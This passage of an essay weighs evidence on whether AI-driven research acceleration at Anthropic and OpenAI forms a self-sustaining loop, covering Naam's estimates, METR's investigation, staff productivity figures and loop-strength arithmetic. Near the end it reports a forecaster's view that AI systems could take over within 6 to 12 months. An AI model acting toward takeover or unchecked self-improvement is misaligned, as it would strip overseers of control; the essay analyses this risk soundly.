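Five of the six values are below the threshold. The sixth combines the highest rate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that few people outside Anthropic would accept.

The return per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold even with the slower rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the agents increasingly valuable.

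A loop can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts and expects them where results are easy to check, as in making a given program run faster. An acceleration might also be narrow, with rapid gains in mathematics and coding but not in work that is harder to evaluate. Progress in mathematics and coding could keep the loop going if those are the skills AI research needs.

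### Naam's second argument

Naam took his 2014 difficulty law from chemistry. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he relies instead on data from AI companies and concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of three hours, 12 times as long. Naam notes that the two sets of tasks are different, but a system that can't reliably finish real research tasks of 15 minutes is some way from running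 a research programme alone.

However, a self-improvement loop doesn't need full autonomy to be strong. If people can correct an agent's mistakes quickly, the agent may still save them most of their time. OpenAI's figures show how often models need help, but not how much the models speed up research.

Naam's corrected 2014 model, in which a first doubling of intelligence led to a fourfold gain in total, amounts to a loop strength of 0.5. His later estimate, that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn a first doubling into a total gain of 2.2 to 2.4 times. Naam has therefore become more sceptical about the strength of the loop. Yet he also expects people, money and hardware to drive AI progress that is incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he writes that he could well be wrong.

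The later argument is much better than the earlier one because it uses evidence about AI research itself and Naam lists what would change his mind. His estimate corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, using the formula that Cunningham's group uses and assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year. The estimate was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in September.

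### Anthropic's acceleration

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup.

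Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a wider overall range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR says its estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

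Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because if AI caused 80% of a 90% increase in speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still short of a doubling.

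The measures of AI's contribution differ greatly in how much they depend on the company's own judgement.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain at Anthropic, April 2026 | about 4 times | Staff estimates |
| Productivity gain with Anthropic's best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | Anthropic |
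| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| OpenAI research tasks under 15 minutes completed without help | 86% | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain among technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' estimates, collected by METR |
| Speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

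METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. Staff answered with little thought, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. The 26% figure also needs care, because Claude worked under human supervision. According to Naam, Anthropic's graph shows that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks and completed none autonomously.

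METR's result is the most independent of the figures about Anthropic, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the removed details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

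METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

Progress may also be getting more expensive. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from useless to superb very suddenly by combining persistence with many easy discoveries. His argument is an analogy,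 and the NanoGPT agents show how the easy discoveries can run out.

Many forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines after METR's report. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### A doubled pace and a weak loop

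Research can double in speed even if the loop can't sustain itself, because staff and hardware are still growing. If they would produce one unit of progress a year by themselves, a loop of strength k turns it into 1/(1 − k) units, by the same sum that described EURISKO's gains. A loop strength of 0.5 would therefore double the pace permanently, but not accelerate it further. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67. If only 80% of the measured 1.9-fold speed-up is due to AI, the strength is about 0.42. This is close to the 0.56 implied by the fourfold productivity gain, and below the threshold at which the loop would sustain itself.

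Naam's estimate fits less well, because a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%, which is below METR's whole range. He wrote before METR published, when there was little sign of any acceleration in the public models of the time. If METR is right about the size of the speed-up and its cause, the loop at Anthropic is probably at least twice as strong as he thought.

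This calculation assumes that the pace of progress has settled, and a single year may be too short for that. A loop with a strength above 1 would also double the pace before raising it further. If the strength stays at 0.5, Anthropic's rate of progress should level off at about twice the old rate for as long as staff and hardware grow as before. If the strength is above 1, the rate would keep rising even if staff and hardware stopped growing.
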